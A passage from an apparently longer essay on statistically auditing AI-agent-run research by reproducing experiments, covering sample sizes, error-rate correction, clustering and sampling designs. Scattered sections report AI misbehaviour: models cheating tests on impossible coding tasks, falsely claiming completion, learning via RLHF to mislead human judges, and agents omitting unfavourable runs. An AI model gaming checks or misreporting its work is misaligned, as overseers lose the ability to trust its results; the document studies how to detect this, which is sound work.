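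The team therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. It could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and Anthropic describes the coding score as still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. The best method therefore worked beyond the original dataset, though much less well on coding.

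The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using the company's own training system. The gain was half a point, within the range of random variation. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top ideas and identify it as a method that had scored 0.78. If Wen and colleagues' more detailed account is right, the team never tried the 0.97 method in production.

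The trial also changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so we can't tell from its result which change mattered. Wen and colleagues suspect that their method of extracting the production model's preferences was too crude. Finding out why a result fails to transfer requires changing one condition at a time. Testing the method directly in production is enough to decide whether to adopt it there, and a result of half a point is useful for that decision.

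Testing on new data can miss a shortcut if the new data is too similar to the old. For each task, Wen and colleagues prepared a second test set from different or harder material to catch methods that worked only on familiar examples. In mathematics and coding, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also passed this second test. The team recommends testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

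### Answering the same question separately

To provide a separate answer, another colleague works only from the question of whether a small language model learns arithmetic faster when its examples are sorted by difficulty. She measures difficulty by the number of carries, whereas the agent had counted the digits in each problem. She also tunes the learning rate separately for sorted and random order, and both runs then need about 9,300 steps. The two teams compare designs and find two differences that could explain the disagreement. When they repeat the agent's version with a learning rate tuned separately for random order, the remaining advantage of sorted order disappears.

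Having a second researcher design a new experiment to answer the same question can expose an unfair baseline, an unsuitable metric or a question that the agent's experiment never properly tested. But both designers may make the same mistake, such as relying on a popular benchmark with faulty labels. Agreement also doesn't show that the agent's experiment was sound, because the second researcher never examines the agent's work. The agent could have invented its data and happened to reach the right conclusion.

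Disagreement needs just as much care, because competent researchers often disagree. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, another part of SCORE, Aczel and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five people reanalyse the original data, each choosing their own methods. Other researchers assessed whether the analyses were statistically appropriate. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result, and 57% came within 0.2. About 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

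These people all had the same data and knew which claim to test. Researchers who also design the study and collect the data make more decisions, so they will probably disagree more often. One contrary answer is therefore a reason to look for the cause, and two or three independent answers would show how much the conclusion depends on who designs the study.

#### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used separate answers to test the agents themselves in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the full study behind the two rejected papers mentioned earlier. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent writes a paper on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the original paper's authors grade it. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

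They used two submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The first submission's question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second's was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is becoming less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, 3,000 dollars of API credit for using the model, and separate funds for computing. The original authors gave the agent's personality paper 2 out of 6 and its table paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

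The agents ran hundreds of experiments without help and wrote a single script to reproduce all the results. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented experiments in the final papers, so a rerun should have passed. The graders objected to the design and the reasoning. In the table study, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, agreed from his own experience that those particular signals fail, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". Even a careful rewrite of the experiment might not have revealed this overclaim, because the experiment's outcome was right.

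The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The grader of the personality paper wrote that it "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. The agent had never seen the paper he was referring to. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. One core member also co-wrote the original table paper.

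They reply that unblinded grading is not ideal but that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they invite other experts to judge the released material. They withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for one of the two questions because the original paper was not yet public. AI reviewers that saw only the finished papers raised many of the same objections, which makes it less likely that the graders invented them. But those reviewers never recommended acceptance, so nobody knows whether they could recognise a good paper. A second run on the table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had similar weaknesses.

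Bias might account for a point on the scale, but not for an objection that any reader can check, such as the objection to generalising from a few failed signals to all possible ones. Two papers are still far too few to estimate how often agents choose poor designs. In a checking programme, the person who writes the separate answer should not be the only judge of the agent's answer, because they will have the same reasons to prefer their own.

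### Matching the depth to the aim

Passing a check at one depth is a poor guide to passing at another. According to the Center for Open Science, SCORE's different measures of whether a finding holds up were only weakly related to one another. A laboratory therefore can't use the pass rate from shallow reruns of every experiment as a substitute for deeper checks.

The error rate a programme reports also depends on how much of each experiment the reproducers redo. Suppose 12 of 100 sampled experiments are faulty: 3 report a number from the wrong run, 5 have faulty code and 4 make an unfair comparison that the report describes accurately. Even if the reproducers make no mistakes, rerunning the code will reveal only the 3 wrong numbers, while rewriting it will also reveal the 5 cases of faulty code. A programme that reruns some experiments and rewrites others will report a rate between 3% and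 8%, depending on the mix.

A workable rule is to choose the shallowest depth that can expose the faults that matter for the aim:

- To find out whether reports match what the agents ran, or to give the people who sign them a reason to be careful, rerun the code and compare the report with the logs.
- To estimate how many results are wrong or overclaimed, rewrite every experiment in the sample, then open the original code and logs and check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Give a random part of the sample separate answers as well, to learn how many design faults the rewrites miss.
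- To decide whether to use a result somewhere else, test it under the conditions in which it will have to work.
- To maintain researchers' own understanding, have them do rewrites or separate answers, because a rerun leaves them almost no decisions to make.

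## Working out how many experiments to redo

The number of experiments to redo depends on what the laboratory wants to learn. If faults are fairly common, a few dozen reproductions will probably find at least one. Estimating the error rate to within a few percentage points takes hundreds. Even a large sample will usually miss a given bad experiment.

### The chance of exposing at least one fault

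Suppose 5% of a laboratory's experiments are faulty, and redoing a faulty experiment exposes the fault 60% of the time. If one experiment is chosen at random and redone, the chance of exposing a fault is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, and the chance of exposing none is 97%. Each further experiment multiplies the chance of exposing none by 0.97, so for two experiments it is 0.97 × 0.97.

Write p for the error rate, s for the sensitivity (the chance that a reproduction exposes a fault when there is one) and n for the number of reproductions. The chance of exposing at least one fault is then

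1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − ps)ⁿ must be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − ps). The table gives this minimum, rounded up.

| Error rate | Reproductions needed if s = 1 | If s = 0.6 | If s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 24 | 49 |
| 10% | 29 | 49 | 99 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 998 |

Only the product of p and s matters, so halving either the error rate or the sensitivity roughly doubles the number of experiments to redo. The last column approximates what a programme would face if people only read the reports, since reviewers in the planted-error tests that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite found between a quarter and a third of the errors. A laboratory can measure its own reproducers' sensitivity by planting known faults in experiments.

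The formula counts only real faults. If reproducers wrongly report a fault in 5% of sound experiments, they have a 95% chance of reporting at least one fault in a batch of 59 sound experiments. A single reported fault therefore means little until someone has confirmed it.

### What a sample with no failures shows

If people redo 60 experiments and find nothing wrong, the error rate could still be above zero. A plausible upper limit is the error rate p at which a sample of n experiments would have only a 5% chance of coming back clean. If reproductions are perfectly accurate, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 60 clean reproductions, the laboratory can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/60, or 5%.

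Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, but says reviewers should first check how thoroughly the trial's researchers looked for harm. For reproductions, that thoroughness corresponds to the sensitivity, s, and the upper limit on the error rate after n clean reproductions becomes 3/(ns). With a sensitivity of 0.6, 60 clean reproductions only bring that limit down to about 8%.

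A laboratory may have a more specific question, such as whether its error rate is 10% or 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out how far a clean result should shift the odds between two such rates. The paper is about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output, but the arithmetic is the same. If reproductions catch every error, each clean one multiplies the odds in favour of 10% by 0.90/0.95. It takes 13 in a row to halve the odds and 43 to cut them to a tenth. If reproductions catch only 60% of errors, the numbers are 23 and 74.

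How far the odds should fall before the laboratory relaxes depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur's rule is to act as if the lower rate is true once the odds on the higher rate are below the harm from a needless delay divided by the harm from wrongly accepting the results. If wrongly accepting them is 100 times as harmful and the odds start even, the odds have to fall below 1 to 100, which takes 86 clean, perfect reproductions. Kaur calculates that distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5% by the same standard takes 915 clean trials.

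### Why the count matters more than the fraction

The formula for the chance of exposing a fault includes the number of reproductions but not the number of experiments in the laboratory. A random sample of a given size is therefore about as informative in a small laboratory as in a large one, even though people often describe a checking programme by its sampling fraction, for example "we redo 2% of our experiments".

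The size of the list matters only when the sample takes up a large part of it. If 5 of 100 experiments are faulty, the chance that the first one drawn is sound is 95/100. The chance that the second is also sound is 94/99, which is slightly lower, because one sound experiment has left the pool. Multiplying these fractions until the product drops below 5% gives the sample size. With perfect reproductions and an error rate of 5%, the laboratory needs the following numbers for a 95% chance of exposing at least one fault:

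| Experiments on the list | Reproductions needed | Sampling fraction | Chance of exposing a fault by redoing 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 45% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 59 | 0.6% | Over 99.9% |

A rule of redoing 2% is therefore almost useless for a small team and more than a large laboratory needs for this purpose.

The chance of catching a particular faulty experiment depends on the fraction of experiments redone. If a laboratory redoes 57 experiments out of 1,000, each has a 5.7% chance of being included. If redoing a faulty experiment exposes the fault 60% of the time, the chance of catching a particular one is 3.4%. If 50 of the 1,000 experiments are faulty, the laboratory has a 95% chance of including at least one of them in its sample, but it will leave about 47 unchecked. To have a 95% chance of including one specific experiment, it would have to redo 950.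 When a decision depends on a single result, people should redo that result rather than rely on a random sample to include it.

### Correcting the observed failure rate

The observed failure rate is the share of reproductions in which the reproducer reported a fault. It differs from the error rate because reproducers miss some faults and raise some false alarms. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and they correct for it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it in a few lines.

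Let q be the observed failure rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance that a reproduction reports a fault in a sound experiment. Reported faults come from faulty experiments that reproducers got right and sound experiments that they got wrong:

q = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected error rate:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose 12% of reproductions fail, the sensitivity is 0.7 and the false alarm rate is 5%. The corrected error rate is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.7 − 0.05), or about 10.8%. Out of 1,000 experiments, about 108 would be faulty and 892 sound. Reproducers would catch about 75 of the faulty ones and wrongly fail about 45 of the sound ones, which adds up to the 120 failures observed. More than a third of those failures are therefore false alarms.

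The corrected figure is close to the observed 12% only because the missed faults and the false alarms nearly cancel out. If the false alarm rate were 1%, the same observations would give an error rate of 15.9%.

The correction can produce an impossible result. If only 4% of reproductions fail when 5% of sound experiments should fail by mistake, the formula gives a negative error rate. Either at least one input is wrong or the number of failures is unusually low by chance. The correction also cannot reveal faults when a check reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported no failures in a batch of work by AI agents handling transactions. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in the batch, but correcting the judge's count for its known sensitivity still gave zero.

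When reproducers can barely tell faulty experiments from sound ones, their sensitivity is close to their false alarm rate. The difference between these two rates is the denominator in the error rate estimate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 0.3 and a false alarm rate of 0.2, one extra failure among 100 reproductions raises the estimated error rate by 10 percentage points.

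#### When the average sensitivity misleads

A single value of s also hides differences between kinds of fault. Suppose reproducers expose 90% of invented results but only 10% of unfair comparisons. A laboratory that plants equal numbers of both would measure a sensitivity of 0.5. If four-fifths of its real faults are unfair comparisons and the rest are invented results, the true sensitivity is 0.26. With a true error rate of 10%, reproducers would expose faults in 2.6% of the experiments they redo. The laboratory would divide this by 0.5 and estimate an error rate of 5.2%, about half the true rate.

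For some faults, the sensitivity may be zero. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. These systems only read the papers, and a person who has to write new code from the description would probably notice some missing information because they need it. But if nobody can expose a certain kind of fault, the estimate will leave it out no matter how many experiments are redone.

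### How uncertain the estimate is

Another random sample of 100 experiments would rarely contain exactly 12 failures again. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. For 12 failures in 100, the exact interval for the observed failure rate runs from 6.4% to 20.0%. Applying the correction to both ends gives an error rate between about 2% and 23%.

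The table repeats this for other sample sizes, always with 12% observed failures, a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Reproductions | Failures | Interval for the observed rate | Interval for the corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 5–24% | 0–30% |
| 100 | 12 | 6–20% | 2–23% |
| 200 | 24 | 8–17% | 4–19% |
| 400 | 48 | 9–16% | 6–16% |
| 1,000 | 120 | 10–14% | 8–14% |

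These are exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals. Rogan and Gladen's original interval relies on a bell-curve approximation, which performs poorly according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same objection to such approximations in AI evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, which is the size of most imaginable checking programmes. The approximation is still good enough for planning. To get within d of the true error rate, a laboratory needs roughly

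n = 3.84 × q(1 − q) ÷ (d² × (s − f)²)

In the example, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 385 reproductions. About 150 would be enough if the reproducers made no mistakes.

Comparing two error rates requires redoing even more experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% between one model and its successor, a laboratory would have to redo about 430 experiments run by each model, even if every reproduction were perfect. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, Kaur puts the number at 4,670 per model.

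#### Uncertainty in the sensitivity and false alarm rate

The table treats s and f as known, but a laboratory has to estimate them too. Edwards and colleagues use an HIV survey in East Africa to show how much this can matter. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. After correction the estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the test's false alarm rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

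The same thing would happen to a laboratory that measured s and f in a small trial. Suppose its reproducers catch 28 of 40 experiments with planted faults and wrongly fail 2 of 40 sound ones. With 100 reproductions, uncertainty about s and f raises the standard error of the corrected error rate from 5.0 to 7.0 points. If the laboratory redoes 1,000 experiments, the standard error is still 5.1 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about f, the false alarm rate.

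An easier remedy is to investigate every failure and discard the false alarms. If people do this reliably, f is zero and the error rate is the share of confirmed faults divided by the sensitivity. Suppose 8 of the 12 failures are confirmed as faults. The estimate is then 0.08 ÷ 0.7, or 11.4%, with a standard error of 4.1 points. Investigating the 12 failures improves the estimate more than 900 extra reproductions would.

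### Experiments that fail together

Faults in AI-run experiments are likely to come in groups. A bug in a shared script affects every experiment that uses it, and agents running on the same model may make the same poor choice many times.

If people draw experiments at random from the complete list, and only want to know about the experiments on that list, the calculations above hold however the faults are grouped. But random draws are inconvenient, because each experiment may need its own software and data. A laboratory may be tempted to pick a few projects, set each one up once and redo several experiments in it.

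Suppose 1,000 experiments belong to 20 projects of 50 each, and a leak in one project's script has made all 50 of its experiments faulty. If people redo 60 experiments drawn at random from the whole list, and make no mistakes, they have a 96% chance of exposing the problem. If they pick 6 projects at random and redo 10 experiments in each, the chance is only 30%, because the faulty project has to be among the 6.

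Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, which goes back to Leslie Kish's work in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of experiments redone per group, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how similar experiments in a group are. If ρ is 0, they fail independently, and if it is 1, they all fail or all pass. If the error rate is p and one experiment in a group is faulty, the probability that another in that group is also faulty is p + ρ(1 − p). For an error rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.1, that is 19%.

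Dividing the number of reproductions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Ten experiments from each of ten projects, with a ρ of 0.1, have a design effect of 1.9. The 100 reproductions are therefore worth about 53 independent ones, and the confidence interval is about 38% wider than it would be with 100 independent ones. Redoing more experiments from the same project soon adds little, because at this ρ a project can never be worth more than 1/ρ, or ten, independent experiments.

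Realistic values of ρ for AI-run experiments are hard to find. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in information that an AI agent writes and stores for itself, used 36 facts with ten runs each and measured a ρ of 0.077. That gives a design effect of 1.69, which raises the number of runs needed for one of its comparisons from 97 to 164 per group. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same item ten times and found that the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, which implies a much higher ρ. Two experiments in a project are less alike than two ratings of one item, so 0.077 is probably the better guide. A laboratory can estimate its own ρ by redoing at least two experiments in each of many projects.

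Grouping also matters when a laboratory uses last month's sample to predict next month's error rate, even if it drew the sample at random. A hundred experiments built on one codebase can show how often experiments on that codebase went wrong, but next month's agents may use a different one. The number of separate codebases, datasets and models in the sample may therefore matter more for prediction than the number of experiments.

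Agents that exchange messages may need to be counted as one group. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, ran groups of eight copies of one model. After 30 rounds of conversation about a budget, the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that never talked. They conclude that each group of interacting agents is one observation. But copies that spent the same number of steps writing only to themselves shifted about three-quarters as far, and the remaining difference could be chance. A shift in personality answers also doesn't show that the agents will make the same research mistakes. Treating agents that share notes as one group is a sensible precaution, but this study is weak evidence for any particular ρ.

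The effective sample size is good enough for planning, but Kaur warns against putting it into the formula for an exact interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. She recommends a model that includes the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial, in which the error rate varies from group to group. Another option is to repeatedly draw whole groups from the sample, recalculate the error rate each time and see how much it varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with whole papers as the groups, and also varies the sensitivity and false alarm rate in each of its 10,000 rounds. With only a few groups, though, resampling can't show how different the next group might be.

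### Faults that training leaves behind

All these calculations treat s as a fixed number that the laboratory can measure once. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives reasons to expect s to fall. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of AI safety research, and each generation of agents helps to judge whether the next is safe to deploy. It argues that the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent sabotages the work.

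One of their arguments is that what they call optimisation pressure leaves mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers train models partly on human approval, so training discourages the mistakes people notice but not the ones they miss.

Suppose, for illustration, that 8% of experiments have an obvious fault, which checkers expose 90% of the time, and another 4% have a subtle one, which they expose 20% of the time. The error rate is 12%, and checkers expose faults in 8% of experiments, so their average sensitivity is 0.67. If training then removes three-quarters of the obvious faults and none of the subtle ones, the error rate halves to 6%. Exposed faults fall by two-thirds, to 2.6% of experiments, because the average sensitivity drops to 0.43. A laboratory that still corrects with the old sensitivity will estimate an error rate of 3.9%. It will also need 114 reproductions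 for a 95% chance of exposing a fault, up from 36. If only the error rate had fallen, and not the sensitivity, it would need 74.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training makes the remaining errors harder to find, but they don't measure this effect. They cite developers' own reports of models misbehaving on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. These figures don't test the claim about training, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

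The effect has some experimental support. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to win approval for their answers to questions about long texts. People had three minutes to judge each answer. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The model's overall accuracy barely improved. This corresponds to s falling from 0.59 to 0.35. At an error rate of 5%, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of exposing a fault would rise from about 100 to about 170. In a similar experiment with short programs, training also made wrong answers harder to spot, even though people had ten minutes and could run the code. The trained model had learnt to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

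These models had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, and the judges had limited time. Reproducing an experiment over several days is a much stronger check. Training that rewards convincing reports may also not affect reproduction, because it hides faults only from people who read the reports. That would change if developers used the results of reproductions as a training signal, because agents would then learn to avoid only the faults that reproducers find. To keep its estimate honest, a laboratory should leave at least some reproductions out of training and measure s again for each new model. Otherwise it can't tell whether a fall in failures, such as the one between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on integrity questions, means that the research improved or that the faults became harder to find.

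Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make "alien" mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. Their example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A reader might well overlook the name. Someone rewriting the experiment would probably happen to choose a different name and get a different result, so a rewrite may have much higher sensitivity than reading for this kind of mistake.

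#### Errors that many results share

They also argue that AI agents' errors are more correlated than those of human researchers, because the agents share weights, training data and methods. A higher correlation (ρ) lowers the effective sample size and weakens checks by AI reproducers. Two independent reproducers that each expose 60% of faults would together expose 84%, but two that always miss the same faults would expose only 60%.

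Correlation between models' errors has been easier to measure than optimisation pressure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine AI judges that was worth about two independent votes.

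Part of this correlation comes from the questions and would affect any checker. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) asked three copies of the same model to work out what a teammate was thinking. With Claude models, all three were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Using different models removed the correlation specific to one model, but not the correlation caused by some cases being hard for everyone. None of these studies examined faults in research, so they support the direction of the argument but don't provide a value of ρ for the formula.

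Correlated errors are most harmful when a conclusion rests on many results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is safe. If each had an independent 20% chance of being misleading, the chance of all ten being misleading would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that they all mislead is at least 10%. Rewriting all ten experiments would not reduce that risk, because every rewrite would start from the same theory. A separate answer from someone free to reject the theory might expose the mistake, which would count against all ten papers.

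## Choosing which experiments to redo

A sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate only if every experiment had a known chance of selection. This requires a complete list of the experiments, which statisticians call the sampling frame, and a rule for drawing from it.

### Listing the experiments

Agents choose what to report and may favour their best results, as did the two systems that Luo and colleagues tested. A list of the reports they hand in is the easiest to compile, but a sample drawn from it will reflect those choices, and whoever draws it may never learn about the runs the agents left out.

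Abandoned experiments can also contain serious mistakes. An agent with a bug in its training script may conclude that a good idea doesn't work and drop it, and nobody will look at the idea again. Negative conclusions like this are results too, so they belong on the list of results to sample from.

A better list comes from the computing system that launches the jobs, because it records each run whether or not the agent mentions it. Each report should list which of these runs it covers and what happened to the rest. The launch records won't include runs that an agent planned but never started, like the four that Claude Fable 5 left out of its launch script, so the laboratory should also keep the original plan. Luo and colleagues similarly recommend that developers log every step of the workflow and release the logs and code with the finished research.

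### What to draw, and when

Someone also has to decide what counts as one item on the list. In the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, agents ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, so the same work could count as two projects or as several hundred experiments.

| Unit | What one draw covers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement in a report | Reports with many claims come up most often |
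| Run | One execution of the code, with one setting and one seed | Experiments with many runs come up most often, and a single run rarely contains a comparison |
| Experiment | All the runs behind one comparison | Someone has to decide where each experiment begins and ends |
| Project | Everything an agent did on a question | Each draw is expensive, so the sample is small |

The experiment is usually the best unit to sample, because it is the smallest unit that has a conclusion to check. The laboratory should write down in advance what counts as one experiment, and the agent should not apply that rule itself. The laboratory also has to state the unit whenever it publishes an error rate, because the failure rate in *Into the Unknown* was far higher for whole papers than for individual questions.

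Experiments should go on the list for sampling when they start, but the sample should not be drawn until the reports are final and the files are locked. If a team knows beforehand which experiments people will redo, it can take extra care with those, and the sample will look better than the rest. If it can still edit a report after the draw, it can soften or withdraw the claim. A claim withdrawn after selection should therefore stay in the sample as originally written.

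Experiments that turn out to be impossible to redo should stay in the sample, because replacing them with easier ones would bias it. If 10 out of 100 selected experiments can't be redone and 9 of the other 90 are faulty, then between 9% and 19% of the sample is faulty. SCORE's researchers had this problem with most of the papers in their sample, because they couldn't get the data. A laboratory can largely avoid it by requiring agents to save their code, data and settings.

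### Random or targeted choice

Replication researchers in other sciences choose studies differently depending on what they want to know. Large projects that assess a whole field try to pick a representative set, ideally at random, according to FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study*, a chapter from a handbook on replication. Individual researchers usually pick a finding they doubt or want to build on. FORRT therefore warns against treating the overall success rate of published replications as the success rate of a field.

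Even a large project can end up with a biased selection. *Proposal of a Selection Protocol for Replication of Studies*, written for a project in sports and exercise science, warns against choosing studies because they look easy to replicate or because the replicators expect a different result. The project's organisers plan to identify a representative set of studies they could feasibly replicate, then pick from it at random. A laboratory that does the same has to remember which experiments it excluded, such as those that used the most computing power, because its error rate won't apply to them.

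A purely random sample consists mostly of routine experiments, so it will probably miss the few results that a major decision, such as a release, depends on. Those results need targeted checks.

#### Scoring the candidates

Researchers have tried to make targeted choices more systematic. Pittelkow and colleagues surveyed psychologists who had carried out replications and, in *The process of replication target selection in psychology*, grouped their reasons for choosing a study into interest, doubt, impact, methodology and feasibility. Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, turn two of these considerations into a formula:

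replication value = value × uncertainty

Value here means how much depends on being right about a claim, and uncertainty is the probability of being wrong about it. Neither is easy to measure, so they use citations per year as a stand-in for value and 1/√n for uncertainty, where n is the number of participants. They suggest scoring all the candidates, examining the highest-scoring ones in detail and choosing from those.

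Isager and colleagues first tested the formula by comparing 167 psychology studies that other researchers had already replicated with 4,071 that mostly had not been. The replicated studies had a median score of 1.01, against 0.22 for the others, and a randomly chosen replicated study had about an 80% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one from the comparison group. The score therefore roughly matches what replicators already choose, but they may not be choosing well. Isager and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and don't recommend using the formula without further validation.

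New AI-run experiments have no citations, but a laboratory could instead count the decisions and later experiments that depend on each result, and use the number of random seeds as n. A result that 12 later experiments rely on and that comes from 4 seeds would score 12/√4, or 6. One that 20 experiments rely on and that comes from 100 seeds would score 2. However, a bug affects all 100 seeds equally, so the score misses many of the errors in AI-run experiments. People's doubts about a result may be a better guide. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* mentions a proposal to choose which findings to replicate by using prediction markets, in which people bet on whether a finding will replicate.

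### Combining random and targeted choice

A laboratory can check important experiments more often and still get an unbiased error rate. It divides the list into groups, called strata, draws at random within each group, and then weights the results by the size of the group. In this example, the reproducers make no mistakes and the laboratory redoes 50 experiments from each of two groups:

| Group | Experiments | Redone | Found faulty | Estimated faulty in the whole group |
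|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 100 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 20 |
| Routine | 900 | 50 | 3 (6%) | 54 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 13 | 74 |

The estimated error rate for the whole list is 74 out of 1,000, or 7.4%. The error rate in the sample is 13%, but it would be wrong to report that as the overall rate, because high-stakes experiments make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the list.

With a purely random sample of 100, the laboratory would have redone about 10 high-stakes experiments and found about 2 of the 20 faulty ones, instead of 10. But its estimate of the overall error rate would have been slightly more precise, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points instead of 3.0.

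The laboratory can get the same estimate by counting each fault as 1 divided by the experiment's chance of selection. High-stakes experiments had a 1 in 2 chance, so each of the 10 faults found in them counts as 2. Routine experiments had a 1 in 18 chance, so each of the 3 faults found in them counts as 18. The total is again 10 × 2 + 3 × 18 = 74. This works even if every experiment has a different chance of selection, as long as the laboratory knows each chance and none is zero. The laboratory can therefore score each experiment by how much harm a mistake would do and make its chance of selection proportional to that score.

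Under that rule, the unweighted 13% is also the share of what the laboratory has at stake that depends on faulty experiments. This holds if a mistake in a high-stakes experiment is nine times as harmful as one in a routine experiment, because high-stakes experiments were nine times as likely to be drawn.

If an experiment with a 1% chance of selection is selected and turns out to be faulty, it counts as 100 experiments, which adds 10 percentage points to the estimated share of faulty experiments in a list of 1,000. Setting a minimum chance for every experiment prevents such large jumps and limits how far a team can protect its own work by calling it unimportant. The laboratory can give experiments whose results decide a release a 100% chance, so that each counts as one experiment. If someone later asks for another experiment to be redone because it looks suspicious, the laboratory should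 redo it but leave it out of the estimate.

### Checking more after a failure

The amount of checking can also depend on recent results. In 1943 Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, proposed a plan for factory production lines that Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes in two steps:

1. Check every item until i in a row have passed.
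2. Then check only a random fraction f of the items. As soon as one fails, go back to checking everything.

If a share p of the items is faulty, the average fraction that inspectors check is

F = f ÷ (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

The formula follows from how long each step lasts. Checking every item lasts for (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) ÷ (p(1 − p)ⁱ) items on average, because each faulty item restarts the count. Sampling lasts for 1/(fp) items on average, because it ends only when inspectors pick a faulty item.

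With i = 30, f = 5% and an error rate of 2%, inspectors check about 42 items in the first step and about 50 of the next 1,000. That makes 92 out of 1,042, or about 9%. If the error rate is 10%, they check about 226 items in the first step and 10 of the next 200. That makes 236 out of 426, or about 55%.

| Error rate before checks | Share of experiments redone | Error rate after correcting the faults found |
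|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 9% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 8% | 39% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 55% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 98% | 0.5% |

The remaining error rate never rises above about 4.9%, because a laboratory with more faults also does more checks. This limit is the plan's main attraction, but it depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI-run experiments.

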